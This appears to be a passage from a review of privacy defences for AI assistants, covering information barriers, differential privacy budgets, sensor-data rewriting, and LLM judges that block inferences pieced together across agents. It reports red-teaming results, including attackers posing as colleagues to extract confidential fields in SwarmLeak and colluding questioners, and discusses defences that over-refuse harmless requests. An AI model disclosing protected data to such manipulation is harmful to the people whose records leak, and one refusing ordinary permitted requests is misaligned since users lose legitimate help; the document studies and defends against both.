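*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that restricts data at the point of sending. FlowSeal labels sensitive records with their owner, using information such as email senders and document permissions. A summary inherits the labels of all its sources, so sharing it requires permission for each one. Code intercepts every attempt to write or share something, allowing approved recipients and blocking banned ones. For anyone else, a separate model compares the draft with the protected records and answers only "safe"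 or "blocked".

Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks. The most useful prompt-based defence completed 75.9% of the tasks but leaked up to 54.7% of the items. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, a defence that only advised the agent leaked 34.7%, and FlowSeal leaked nothing.

Shim and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Under one attack, removing the code that intercepts messages raised leakage from 0.5% to 28.4%. Leakage was 24.9% when the separate model allowed everything, and the agent completed no ordinary tasks when that model blocked everything. The code guarantees that a check takes place, but the result depends on a model's judgement (a later section covers such judgements).

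FlowSeal also restricts legitimate sharing too much. In a test where the owner would have agreed if asked, it completed only 32.7% of the disclosures, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences, mainly because FlowSeal's agent asked for permission less often.

### Checking the audience before using a memory

An assistant with a long memory may bring something Ana said in private into a conversation with others. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, attaches to each memory the set of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Before the model receives a memory, the software checks that every current viewer belongs to that set:

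current viewers ⊆ original audience

If Ana tells her assistant in private that she wakes at four, that memory is for Ana alone, so the assistant doesn't use it when her manager joins the conversation. The assistant can bring up a deadline discussed in a chat with her manager whenever Ana and her manager talk. If it can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories.

This rule limits compositional leakage too. The model can combine only public facts and things that everyone in the conversation was present for. It might still draw a conclusion that the manager would never have reached, but it wouldn't supply any new private facts.

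Liu tested the software on 79 invented scenarios, and no forbidden memory reached the model. The software correctly fell back on public memories in all 16 cases that called for it. Liu states that the first result holds "by construction", because the rule is a simple comparison of sets. The scenarios test whether the software applies the rule, but not how often a real assistant gets the list of people wrong.

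The rule ignores the purpose of a disclosure. If Ana once told her manager in confidence that she had insomnia, the assistant could bring it up with him during her appraisal. The rule can also block harmless uses. If her sister and her doctor each know about the insomnia from separate conversations, the assistant can't use either memory when all three talk together. Liu accepts this drawback, and also shows summaries that mix facts from different audiences only to the owner, since the software can't check them fact by fact.

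This design also needs declassification. Only Ana may see the entries in her private calendar, so an assistant answering her employer couldn't use Thursday's clinic appointment and might offer that hour as free. Her assistant needs permission to say she is busy without giving the reason.

### On-device and secure cloud processing

A phone that analyses Ana's records itself doesn't have to send them to anyone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists other advantages: users control their own devices, researchers can inspect the hardware and software, and Apple has no special access. But larger models don't fit on a phone, so Apple sends more demanding requests to its Private Cloud Compute servers. The servers are meant to use personal data only to answer the request, and not to keep it. Apple also promises that its staff have no privileged access while the servers run, that an attacker can't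 single out one user's requests, and that outside researchers can verify these protections.

This year Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the requirements are unchanged, although the hardware now includes Nvidia and Intel processors. Google Cloud adds that the design protects data during processing and that the host machines' software is open to inspection. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, called Apple's original design far better than many existing designs, but noted that the promise to keep no data could hold only if Apple used the servers to run models and not to train them.

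These measures protect Ana from a curious employee at the cloud company, a thief who copies a server's disk, or a firm that would like to keep her requests. They also let her assistant estimate her mood without the company receiving the result. But they don't restrict the assistant, which has to read the data to do its job. As Sullivan observes, encryption can't stop an assistant from misusing access it already has. Ana's phone could combine her trips, sleep and night-time requests without sending any data to Apple, conclude that she is probably depressed, and then hint at it in a message to her manager.

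### What to send Ana's employer

Ana's assistant could answer the request for her free hours in several ways. The table uses the invented figures from earlier and a starting probability of 5%.

| What the employer's assistant receives | Likelihood ratio | Probability of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Raw phone, watch and speaker records | 14.4 to 36 | 43% to 65% |
| A summary that mentions broken sleep | 4 | 17% |
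| All her free hours, none before eleven | 2 | 10% |
| Two free hours, both after eleven | 1.15 | 6% |

For the last row, suppose that people who don't avoid mornings pick two hours at random from an eight-hour day starting at nine. Both hours fall after eleven 54% of the time (6/8 × 5/7). People who avoid mornings always pick two hours after eleven. They make up 40% of depressed employees and 20% of the others, so about 72% of depressed employees and 63% of the others would send two hours after eleven, a ratio of 1.15.

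To arrange one meeting, an employee's assistant should send her employer only two free hours. If it did this every week, evidence about her private state would build up, and limiting that requires a different kind of safeguard. Raw records are the worst choice because the employer, even if it has no interest in her mood today, could later search them for signs of something else, such as a pregnancy. A summary of the records would suit only a recipient such as the occupational health service.

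The barriers can follow from this choice. One assistant has Ana's sleep record but can't contact her employer. Another has her calendars and can send her free hours, but can't read her health data. Ana tells the second assistant not to book anything before eleven, without giving a reason. She has then declassified one small result of her health data herself, so neither assistant has to decide whether that is appropriate.

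### How barriers fail

Combining labels protects a conclusion only as well as the most restricted piece of data behind it. If the notice explaining the clinic's codes is in Ana's private email, the combined label lets only her read anything derived from it. If the clinic also posts the codes on its website, anyone may read them. Ana's colleagues may read "Clinic, B" in her calendar, so the combined label then lets an assistant tell them that she is seeing a psychiatrist. To prevent this, someone has to notice the combination in advance and either give it a stricter label or keep the two pieces separate.

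Filters have the same weakness when they treat each fact separately. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that a region, a family structure, an allergy and a set of unavailable dates could together identify someone, even after the filter has made each one vague. They point out that exact values would reveal more, but that doesn't show that the vague ones are safe. FlowSeal leaked slightly more when an attack split a task across two channels, because each message could look harmless alone.

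A wall between two sets of data fails if the same agent can read both. Brewer and Nash count a person who runs two programs as one reader, since otherwise an analyst could open a competitor's files by starting a second program. An assistant that keeps its memory between chats should also count as one reader. For example, an OpenAI dot that learns about Ana's sleep by text message could use that information in Slack. Separate accounts with separate memories are a barrier, as long as she doesn't ask about her sleep in the work account.

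Even when a barrier blocks every protected word, an agent can still reveal some information through the form of its ordinary outputs, such as which tools it uses and in what order.

A barrier can also be so strict that people avoid it, as happened with ChatGPT's separate health space.

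## Limiting what repeated answers reveal

Ana's employer can ask for her free and busy times every week, and each reply adds some evidence. Suppose that in any week 90% of depressed employees and 60% of others keep their mornings clear (these numbers are invented too). One week of clear mornings has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that Ana is depressed from 5% to about 7%. A reviewer might well accept that increase. Ten such weeks, if independent given her state, have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability to about 75%.

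If Ana has never liked mornings, her weekly replies are not independent evidence, and ten identical ones reveal little more than the first. Replies that change with her condition, such as a calendar that empties after each run of bad nights, are more dangerous.

A filter that checks one reply at a time can miss this build-up. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of invented users whose stored memories differed only in the records that pointed to a private fact, such as a health condition. An assistant answered the same 16 everyday questions for both users, and none of the questions named the fact. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from the replies which user the fact applied to. With a filter adapted from AirGapAgent, the classifier's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.96, depending on the language model, compared with between 0.84 and 0.94 without any filter.

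### A cap on the evidence in each answer

*Differential privacy* limits how much any answer can depend on the private data behind it, by adding randomness. In the *local* version, the user's own device adds the randomness before anything leaves it, so the user doesn't have to trust the recipient. A randomised procedure M satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two possible sets of data x and x′ and any answer y,

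Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

The answer's likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 1.105, so one answer can raise the probability of Ana's depression from 5% to at most 5.5%.

In the basic form of *composition*, the rule for combining several answers, the parameters add. Ten answers at 0.1 each total 1, so they multiply the odds by at most e, or about 2.72, and Ana's probability can't rise above about 12.5%. Unlike the 75% figure, this cap doesn't assume independence. If the employer has other information about Ana, the same limit on the odds applies, but the starting point is the probability that information already supports instead of 5%.

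*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) uses a tighter rule, advanced composition, for large numbers of queries. Its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, but it allows a small probability that the limit fails. If that probability is one in a million and ε is 0.1, advanced composition gives a lower total than simple addition only after about 35 answers, so it wouldn't help Ana over ten weeks.

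### What the noise costs

The simplest way to randomise a yes-or-no answer is to tell the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise give the opposite answer. The employer might ask whether Ana is free at nine on Thursday. The last two columns give the highest probability of depression that the guarantee allows if the starting probability is 5%.

| ε for each answer | Answers that are true | Cap after one answer | Cap after ten answers |
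|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 8.0% | 89% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 12.5% | over 99% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 51% | over 99% |

At 0.1 the answer is hardly better than a coin toss, and nobody could schedule a meeting with it. At 3 it is usable, but the guarantee is almost worthless. (The caps are worst cases. Ana's availability at nine is only weak evidence about her health, so the real increase would be much smaller.)

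Noise works better for questions about groups because the errors average out. At ε = 1, a company that asked 10,000 employees whether they were free at nine could estimate the share who were to within about two percentage points, even though 27% of the individual answers would be false.

For scheduling, an answer that doesn't depend on the private state is better. Ana could offer the same two afternoon hours every week, which she chose before she became ill. Repeating them reveals nothing new as long as she doesn't change them when she gets worse.

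Kim and colleagues built DP-MemView as a compromise for assistants that give advice. It keeps the user's memories inside a trusted program. For each question, the program randomly picks an instruction from a fixed public list, favouring those that fit the user's memories. An instruction might be "give advice suited to someone watching their blood sugar". The language model that writes the reply sees the instruction but not the memories. Each pick uses up part of a *privacy budget*, a cap on how much a series of answers may reveal in total. When the budget runs out, the program always picks a generic instruction.

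With a budget of 2, which would cap Ana's probability at 28%, the classifier's AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54 on the main test, where 0.5 is guessing. An AI judge scored how well the replies met the user's real needs. With one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.51, compared with 0.52 when the model could read the memories and 0.43 when it always used generic instructions. However, users without the private fact received more advice meant for someone who had it, with a score of 0.12 compared with 0.04 under generic instructions. In that version the budget allows only three picks per private fact, so a long-term user would mostly get generic advice.

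Budgets run out quickly in other systems too. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) describes this as a severe limit on how many questions a private document search can answer, and proposes using the budget only where public information isn't enough. *PlanTwin* (2026) uses a simpler budget, which limits how much an agent may disclose about each object it works with. Over 58 tasks, the average quality score for its plans fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. But on coding tasks, which repeatedly involved the same objects, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

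### Who keeps the budget

If three of Ana's assistants each send her employer ten answers at ε = 0.1, each can report a total ε of only 1. The employer's total is 3, which raises the cap on its estimate from 12.5% to 51%. All her assistants therefore need to share one privacy budget, tracked by a program on Ana's side that they must consult before replying. This is awkward if the assistants come from different companies. *Agents That Know Too Much* lists accounting over a whole session, rather than for each query, as an open problem even for a single agent.

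Assistants can't trust the recipient to keep the budget, and separate budgets for each recipient fail if recipients share what they learn. Burnat analysed services that give every account its own budget for searching the same documents. If ten accounts with a budget of 1 each pool their results, they leak as much as one account with a budget of 3.16. Fifty accounts leak as much as one with a budget of 7.07. These totals are lower than 10 and 50 because they are calculated with the tighter composition rule. Burnat proposes an audit that assumes a maximum number of cooperating accounts, but acknowledges that accounts could avoid detection by varying their behaviour. Ana's assistants are even less likely to know whether her manager and an HR agent share the answers they get, so it is safer for the assistants to keep one budget for each private state and count answers to everyone against it.

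DP-MemView organises its budget this way. If a request reads a memory that bears on both diabetes and debt, the program charges both topics. When Kim and colleagues charged only one topic, the real total reached 4 while the budget still showed 2. When they removed the cap, the real total reached 5.33. For Ana, those totals would allow probabilities as high as 74% and 92%. The measured leakage rose much less, to AUCs of 0.55 and 0.60.

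Someone also has to decide how long the budget lasts. A budget of 1 that resets every three months allows a total of 4 over a year, and a depressive episode may well continue past a reset.

### Correlated records

A guarantee often applies to one record, such as one night's sleep, but an illness affects many records. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, give the general rule that if a fact changes k records, a guarantee of ε per record becomes kε for the fact. If Ana's depression shows in 90 nights of sleep data, each protected at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for her depression is ε = 9. A product could truthfully advertise ε = 0.1 while guaranteeing her almost no protection, because ε = 9 allows an observer to become over 99% sure that she is depressed.

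The strength of the protection also depends on how a system measures the difference between two values. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) protects medical readings by dividing each reading's range into 999 small steps and applying ε to each step. At ε = 0.1, two readings a tenth of the range apart can differ in likelihood by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This is far weaker protection than the 0.1 in Ana's example. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) warns that systems reporting the same ε may protect different things over different periods, so an assessor should ask what each ε covers before comparing products.

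Adding fresh noise to each answer creates another problem, because a recipient can ask for the same value repeatedly and average the answers. In tests by Anshumaan and colleagues, an attacker's error in reconstructing medical readings fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after sixteen. Their system, RootGuard, adds noise to each reading once and reuses the result, so repeated queries don't help the attacker. It also calculates related values, such as body mass index, from the noisy height and weight. The results are more accurate too, because the system can use the privacy budget for all the expected answers on one noisy copy. The average error in the final medical score was 7.8%, compared with 20.3% when every answer got its own noise.

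This works well for Ana's height. For her calendar, it means giving the same answer whenever someone asks about the same week. What the answers reveal still adds up over ten different weeks, because each week has new data.

A more direct approach is to define the guarantee in terms of the private state itself. Pufferfish, a framework that Lin and colleagues recommend for facts spread over many records, compares the answers a system would give if Ana were depressed with those it would give if she weren't. He, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Nonlinear Processing for Information Privacy in Sensor Networks*, similarly limit how much the data can change the probability of a private fact. Both approaches need a model or examples of how the private state shows up in the data, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model or those examples. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy*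 (2025) also found that a stronger correlation between two data streams can lower the worst-case leakage.

### Agents in sequence

Leakage can also build up within a single reply if several agents work on it in turn. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyse a chain of n agents. Agent i has its own secret Sᵢ, receives the previous agent's output, and produces the output Oᵢ. Each agent's output may share only a limited amount of mutual information with its own secret:

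I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

(This ε is an amount of information and differs from the one in differential privacy.) They then prove a limit on what the final output reveals about all the secrets together:

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + … + 2εₙ₋₁ + εₙ

The proof assumes that the secrets are independent, and that later agents learn about earlier secrets only through the outputs passed along the chain. With five agents and the same ε for each, the limit is 31ε. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage can grow exponentially along the chain and that the earliest agents need the strictest controls.

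The doubling seems to come from the proof rather than the chain. Under the same assumptions, the final output reveals at most εₙ about the last agent's secret. Anything it reveals about the earlier secrets must have come through the previous agent's output, so it can't reveal more about them than that output did. Repeating this argument back to the first agent gives a limit of ε₁ + … + εₙ, or 5ε for five agents. Small leaks still add up, but the theorem gives no reason to worry more about the first agent than the last.

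Neither limit applies when separate assistants hold data on Ana's trips, sleep and night-time requests. Her depression may affect all three, so the three sets of data are not independent.

Asif and Amiri also propose a training method. A second network, the critic, estimates the mutual information between each agent's output and its secret by learning to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. Training penalises the agents for high estimates as well as for wrong answers. The table shows results on medical exam questions for chains built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, first without the penalty and then with it.

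| Agents | Average estimated leakage per agent | Secrets an attacker failed to infer | Ordinary tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49, 0.06 | 42%, 81% | 95%, 89% |
| 5 | 1.05, 0.14 | 21%, 70% | 87%, 81% |

This is a large improvement for a loss of six percentage points in accuracy, but the attacker still inferred 30% of the secrets in the longer chain. The secrets in this test included private prompts and internal routing data, not patients' illnesses. The critic's method tends to give a lower bound on the true leakage, so a low estimate doesn't prove that an agent stays within its limit. Asif and Amiri take the rise from 0.49 to 1.05 as support for their theorem, but those figures average what each agent reveals about its own secret, while the theorem concerns what the final output reveals about all the secrets.

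### Rewriting sensor data before sharing it

A device can also alter its sensor data so that a recipient can still infer some things but not others. *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences* (Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version with three parts. The Estimator is a network that learns to recognise a person's activity and gender from a phone's motion sensors. The Guardian alters the data. The Neutralizer is the training objective, which rewards the Guardian when the Estimator still recognises the activity but assigns each gender a 50% probability.

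On data from 24 people, accuracy fell from 95% to 49% for gender but only from 95% to 94% for activity. The initial 95% was partly due to the same people appearing in both training and testing. For people who were not in the training data, the Estimator recognised gender 75% of the time before the rewriting and 52% afterwards.

*PrivateHub* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to several sensors at once. The researchers first train a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, on sensor streams labelled by activity. They then adjust the model so that its output resembles real data from activities the user is happy to share and differs from data for private ones. The system runs on a local hub, and only the artificial streams leave it.

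A small office study tested PrivateHub with five people in two rooms, who typed, wrote on a whiteboard, stood drinking or took part in Zoom calls. The Zoom calls were the private activity. Sensors recorded carbon dioxide, dust, light, sound level, humidity and temperature. A classifier recognised 93% of the Zoom calls from the raw sensor data, but only 40% with PrivateHub. Its accuracy for the other activities stayed at 95%.

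PrivateHub hides many of the calls, but when the classifier does report one, it is probably right. The classifier still identified 40% of calls, and because it was right about 95% of the other activities, it mistook at most 5% of them for calls. A "call" label is therefore about eight times as likely during a call as during something else. The test covered only five people and two rooms, so these figures could change a lot in another office.

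Simpler methods did worse overall than PrivateHub. On data from a smart home called Milan, PrivateHub hid private periods without lowering the 84% accuracy for the remaining activities. Replacing the private periods with recordings of other activities hid them better but reduced that accuracy to 62%. Adding enough noise to every stream to match PrivateHub's protection reduced it to 64%.

#### A collector who retrains or adds a source

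Both studies tested a collector who trains a new classifier on the altered data. Malekzadeh and colleagues found that such a classifier learned almost nothing useful about gender, though they left a statistical proof to later work. With PrivateHub, retraining raised accuracy for private activities in the Milan home from 39% to 45%, still far below the roughly 80% for raw data. However, Gao and colleagues assume that the collector never sees the raw streams or the model's internal settings. A collector who bought the same product could run labelled recordings through it and might learn much more about how the product alters data.

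Neither study tested a collector with another source of data, and the protection would probably fail against one. Height alone predicted gender with 81% accuracy in the data that Malekzadeh and colleagues used, so a fitness app that asks for height can guess gender however well the Guardian rewrites the motion data. PrivateHub also depends on the assumption that timing reveals nothing by itself. An employer with access to the work calendar can see that Ana has a video call at two without using the office sensors.

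Differential privacy wouldn't hide the calendar either, but it would limit how much more the sensor data could reveal. Rewritten data has no such limit, so a tester should give the attacker the calendar and any other records the real recipient has, then compare the attacker's accuracy with and without the rewritten stream.

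## Having assistants judge whether an answer is safe

As each question arrives, Ana's assistants could also work out what the questioner already knows and refuse if another answer would let them infer something private. This needs no noise or budget, but it relies on a language model's judgement. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (September 2025), Vaidehi Patil, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal tested how well models do this.

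### A questioner and several separate tables

Each agent in the test holds a table that reveals little by itself. In one example, the first table matches customer numbers to names, the second lists purchases, and the third lists insurance claims. Someone who joins the three tables learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

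The questioner is another agent, which starts with a correct plan of which agent to ask at each step and what to ask for. It sends one question at a time, and the agent it asks can answer or refuse. It then draws a conclusion, which a judge model compares with the correct one.

Each of the 119 scenarios has a sensitive target and a harmless one, and both require answers from more than one agent. Patil and colleagues count a sensitive case as blocked if the questioner fails to reach the conclusion, and a harmless case as a success if the questioner reaches it. Qwen3-32B was always both questioner and judge, while the answering agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

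They compared six defences:

- *Plain reasoning.* The agent thinks step by step, using only its own table.
- *List.* It also has a list of the combinations that would be sensitive.
- *List and history.* It can also see the questioner's earlier questions.
- *Modelling the questioner.* It estimates what the questioner knows and wants, and refuses if the questions seem to be collecting most of a sensitive combination. The researchers call this a theory-of-mind defence.
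- *Repeated votes.* One agent votes several times on whether to answer, and a single vote to block is enough.
- *Group votes.* Several agents vote after seeing one another's exchanges with the questioner.

Each cell below gives the share of sensitive cases blocked, then the share of harmless cases that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1%, 68.9% | 34.1%, 65.9% | 70.5%, 63.6% |
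| List | 35.8%, 76.4% | 33.7%, 67.3% | 75.9%, 64.4% |
| List and history | 29.8%, 64.4% | 39.1%, 73.9% | 92.1%, 64.0% |
| Modelling the questioner | 88.8%, 57.1% | 96.6%, 52.9% | 94.2%, 61.6% |
| Repeated votes | 97.1%, 57.4% | 92.7%, 61.0% | 81.1%, 65.6% |
| Group votes | 86.5%, 70.2% | 89.9%, 69.7% | 88.0%, 66.3% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B and Gemini offered no protection. With Qwen3-32B, the questioner reached 68.9% of the sensitive targets and the same share of the harmless ones, and the two rates were also equal with Gemini. The "blocked" cases were therefore probably mistakes by the questioner. GPT-5 did distinguish sensitive targets from harmless ones, and with the list and history it did about as well as with the more elaborate defences.

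The list and history helped the other two models surprisingly little, given that modelling the questioner uses the same information. The prompts may partly explain this. The published prompt for the list-and-history defence gives the agent the options of answering or asking another agent, but not of refusing. The modelling prompt includes an explicit question about whether the questioner has adversarial intent, which may account for some of Gemini's jump from 39.1% to 96.6%.

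### The price of refusing

With Gemini, modelling the questioner blocked more sensitive cases than group voting did, but it also let far fewer harmless ones succeed. Which method is better depends on how common hostile questioners are. Suppose that 30 of every 3,000 series of questions come from someone seeking a private fact. Modelling would stop two more of those 30 than group voting would, but also about 500 more of the 2,970 harmless ones. Few people would keep using such an assistant for scheduling, though a psychiatric clinic might accept the extra blocking.

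Patil and colleagues also report how often a defence handled both halves of a scenario correctly. Group voting with Gemini did best, at 61.8%, compared with 20.5% for plain reasoning.

### Whether the group adds anything

On Qwen3-32B, repeated voting by one agent did as well as group voting. The average of the two rates was 78.7% for repeated voting and 78.4% for group voting, and repeated voting got both halves right more often (57.4% against 52.9%). Group voting did better on both measures with Gemini and GPT-5.

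Even these comparisons are uncertain. The percentages for repeated votes on Qwen3-32B fit 68 scenarios and those for group votes fit 104, so both seem to leave out some of the 119 scenarios, and not the same ones. Patil and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B and Gemini at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output nearly the same every time. If they kept that setting for the repeated votes, the votes were nearly identical, and the benefit came from asking the model the question rather than from counting its answers.

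The group's voting rule is also unclear. Patil and colleagues mostly write that one vote to block is enough, but in a worked example about company flights they describe a majority vote. If five independent voters each objected to 60% of dangerous questions and, wrongly, to 10% of harmless ones, a group that needed only one objection would refuse 99% of the dangerous questions and 41% of the harmless ones. A group that needed a majority would refuse 68% and about 1%.

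Sharing histories also creates a new store of data. Each voter sees what the others have already told the questioner, so the log of a vote can hold the pieces of information that the agents are trying to keep apart. If Ana's health, calendar and speaker assistants voted this way, three companies might end up with a record that none of them had before. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that messages between agents leak far more than final outputs do, and an audit of the outputs alone would miss these logs. Sharing labels, such as "has received free hours for three weeks", instead of the answers themselves would be safer.

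### What table joins leave out

A join between tables has a definite answer, as do the puzzles in TOP-Bench and MemJoin. The defenders can also know in advance which combination is sensitive, since the prompts for both modelling and group voting specify it. But nobody has told Ana's assistants that her late free hours are revealing when combined with last spring's calendar.

The fixed questioner is another limit. Giving it the plan removes one source of failure, and Patil and colleagues regard the result as close to an upper bound on leakage under good planning. But Qwen3-32B still missed about a third of the harmless targets under plain reasoning. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes. Several questioners could also each ask for one piece and pool the answers later, so each history would look harmless on its own.

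### Splitting the check among agents

*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides the judgement among three agents. The first extracts the events from a meeting transcript, the second marks each event private or public, and the third writes a summary for someone who joined late, after the others had discussed a secret about that person. The summary should leave out the secret and keep the public details.

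The researchers varied what the checker passes on and whether the writer can see the transcript. Each cell gives the share of summaries that leaked the secret, then the share that omitted public information.

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.5%, 23.5% | 23.0%, 12.0% |
| One agent, told to work through the same steps | 3.0%, 27.5% | 2.0%, 32.5% |
| Three agents, private events marked | 24.0%, 23.5% | 5.0%, 20.0% |
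| Three agents, private events marked, no transcript for the writer | 13.0%, 23.5% | 8.5%, 10.0% |
| Three agents, public events only | 3.0%, 19.5% | 15.0%, 9.0% |
| Three agents, public events only, no transcript for the writer | 9.0%, 26.0% | 15.0%, 8.5% |

The 18% reduction in leaks that the abstract reports for GPT-4o is the drop from 23.0% to 5.0% in the third row, where omissions rose from 12.0% to 20.0%. A single agent that worked through the steps leaked even less but left out much more. The main benefit of the extra agents was a more useful summary at a tolerable leakage rate.

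In the last row, the writer receives only what the checker has judged to be public. This acts as an information barrier, but it depends on the checker's judgement. GPT-4o's summaries still leaked the secret 15.0% of the time, presumably because the checker had let it through.

On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of everyday messages and emails, the three agents improved privacy by 15 to 19 percentage points with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and hardly reduced helpfulness. In *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), however, four smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each leaked more with this method than with no privacy defence. The leak rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9.7% to 21.1%, although its replies also became more helpful. A small model running locally on a watch or phone may therefore be poorly suited to this kind of check.

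Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a single prompt that has the model describe every information flow by the five parameters of contextual integrity, then allow or withhold each one. On PrivacyLens, it cut GPT-4o's leakage from 33.1% to 8.3%. With OpenAI's o3 and live tools such as Gmail, it cut leakage from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

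### Training agents on privacy norms

A prompt has to work anew on every request, and it often makes a model overcautious. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) instead trained models by rewarding them for completing tasks with appropriate information and penalising them for disclosing inappropriate information. With Mistral 7B, a reasoning prompt reduced leakage on PrivacyLens from 47.9% to 28.8%, but helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 on a three-point scale. After training, leakage was 31.1% and helpfulness was 1.84. Training reduced Qwen2.5 14B's leakage from 52.9% to 33.9% with almost no loss of helpfulness. Llama 3.1 8B leaked about as much after training (18.5%) as before (18.2%), though its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.05 to 1.18.

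PrivAct trains a team of agents, one to check a draft and one to revise it. Let L be the share of the sensitive items that a reply reveals and H its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

−min(√L + H² + b₁, 1) if anything leaks

b₂ + (1 − b₂)H² if nothing leaks

A helpful reply that leaks scores no higher than an unhelpful one that leaks, and often lower, so the agents can't gain by accepting a small leak for a better answer. The setting b₂ is the reward for a reply that is safe but useless. When Cheng and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.45, leakage from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 12.1% to 6.3% and helpfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The untrained team had 9.7% leakage and 0.71 helpfulness. Someone who deploys such a model is therefore choosing a balance between leakage and helpfulness, and should know what that balance is.

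The choice of judge affects these results. Training Mistral 7B at b₂ = 0.45 cut leakage from 20.0% to 9.4% and left helpfulness almost unchanged, as scored by the main judge, which was also Mistral 7B. When GPT-4o judged the same replies, leakage fell from 28.8% to 17.5%, but helpfulness also fell, from 0.71 to 0.62.

Cheng and colleagues then tested their trained Llama model on Patil's scenarios. The share of scenarios in which it handled both halves correctly rose from 42.4% to at most 46.3%. Training a model to withhold stated secrets evidently does little to protect secrets that someone can piece together. TOP-Align, which trains directly on conclusions pieced together in this way, did better on its own kind of test.

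Human judgements can also guide the training. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on replies in situations where current models leak private information, and used the annotators' explanations to score new replies. This is a better basis for norms than using one model to judge another, though an average over 599 people may still not match what Ana wants her manager to know.

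#### Rewarding replies that don't depend on the secret

All these rewards depend on a judge that looks for disclosed items. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of invented users with the same task but different private facts, and penalised the agent when a second model could tell from its actions which user it was serving. The penalty is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the agent learns to keep the ratio near 1 by acting in ways that are about equally likely for either user.

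In one case, an agent told a shop's assistant that its user was retired and had financial difficulties. A judge looking for stated secrets approved the message, but the second model estimated that it fitted the true user about 29 times better than the alternative.

On the harder of two shopping tests, an observer could pick the right user about 90% of the time when Qwen3-8B had no privacy training. After privacy training, the observer was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and the agent completed 83.8% of tasks instead of 58.6%. Training on the task alone raised the observer's accuracy to about 95%, which suggests that agents learn to overshare when it helps them finish. Penalising the agent only for secrets it stated left the observer's accuracy at 75%. The method worked less well on emails and other messages, where the observer's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%.

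This is the closest match to Ana's problem. Her assistant would pass if its reply to her employer looked the same whether or not she was depressed. But He and colleagues trained each version only once, and the shop's assistant asked a scripted question. They also had to decide which facts to vary, so a state that nobody thought to include would get no protection.

### Newer models under pressure

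The models in Patil's test date from 2025. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2026 and two older ones on an easier judgement. Each model had a confidential record and a clear rule against posting any of five fields from it in a group chat, while an attacker posing as a colleague tried to get the model to reveal them. In half of the runs, four attackers worked together, sharing the text allowance that a lone attacker had in the other runs.

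| Model | Runs with a leak, one attacker | Runs with a leak, four attackers | Runs in which the model looked up a protected field, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (2026) | 99.4% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 95.2% |
| GLM 5.2 (2026) | 0.6% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

A recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. GLM 5.2 is the most encouraging case, since it often consulted the record but almost never posted information from it. Muse Glimmer rarely opened the record at all, and because the test didn't score the legitimate work, we can't tell whether it was discreet or just unhelpful. Farajidizaji and colleagues add that seeing no leaks in 336 runs doesn't rule out a true rate of about 1%. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and at GLM 5.2's rate of one leak in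 168 runs, 116 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one leak.

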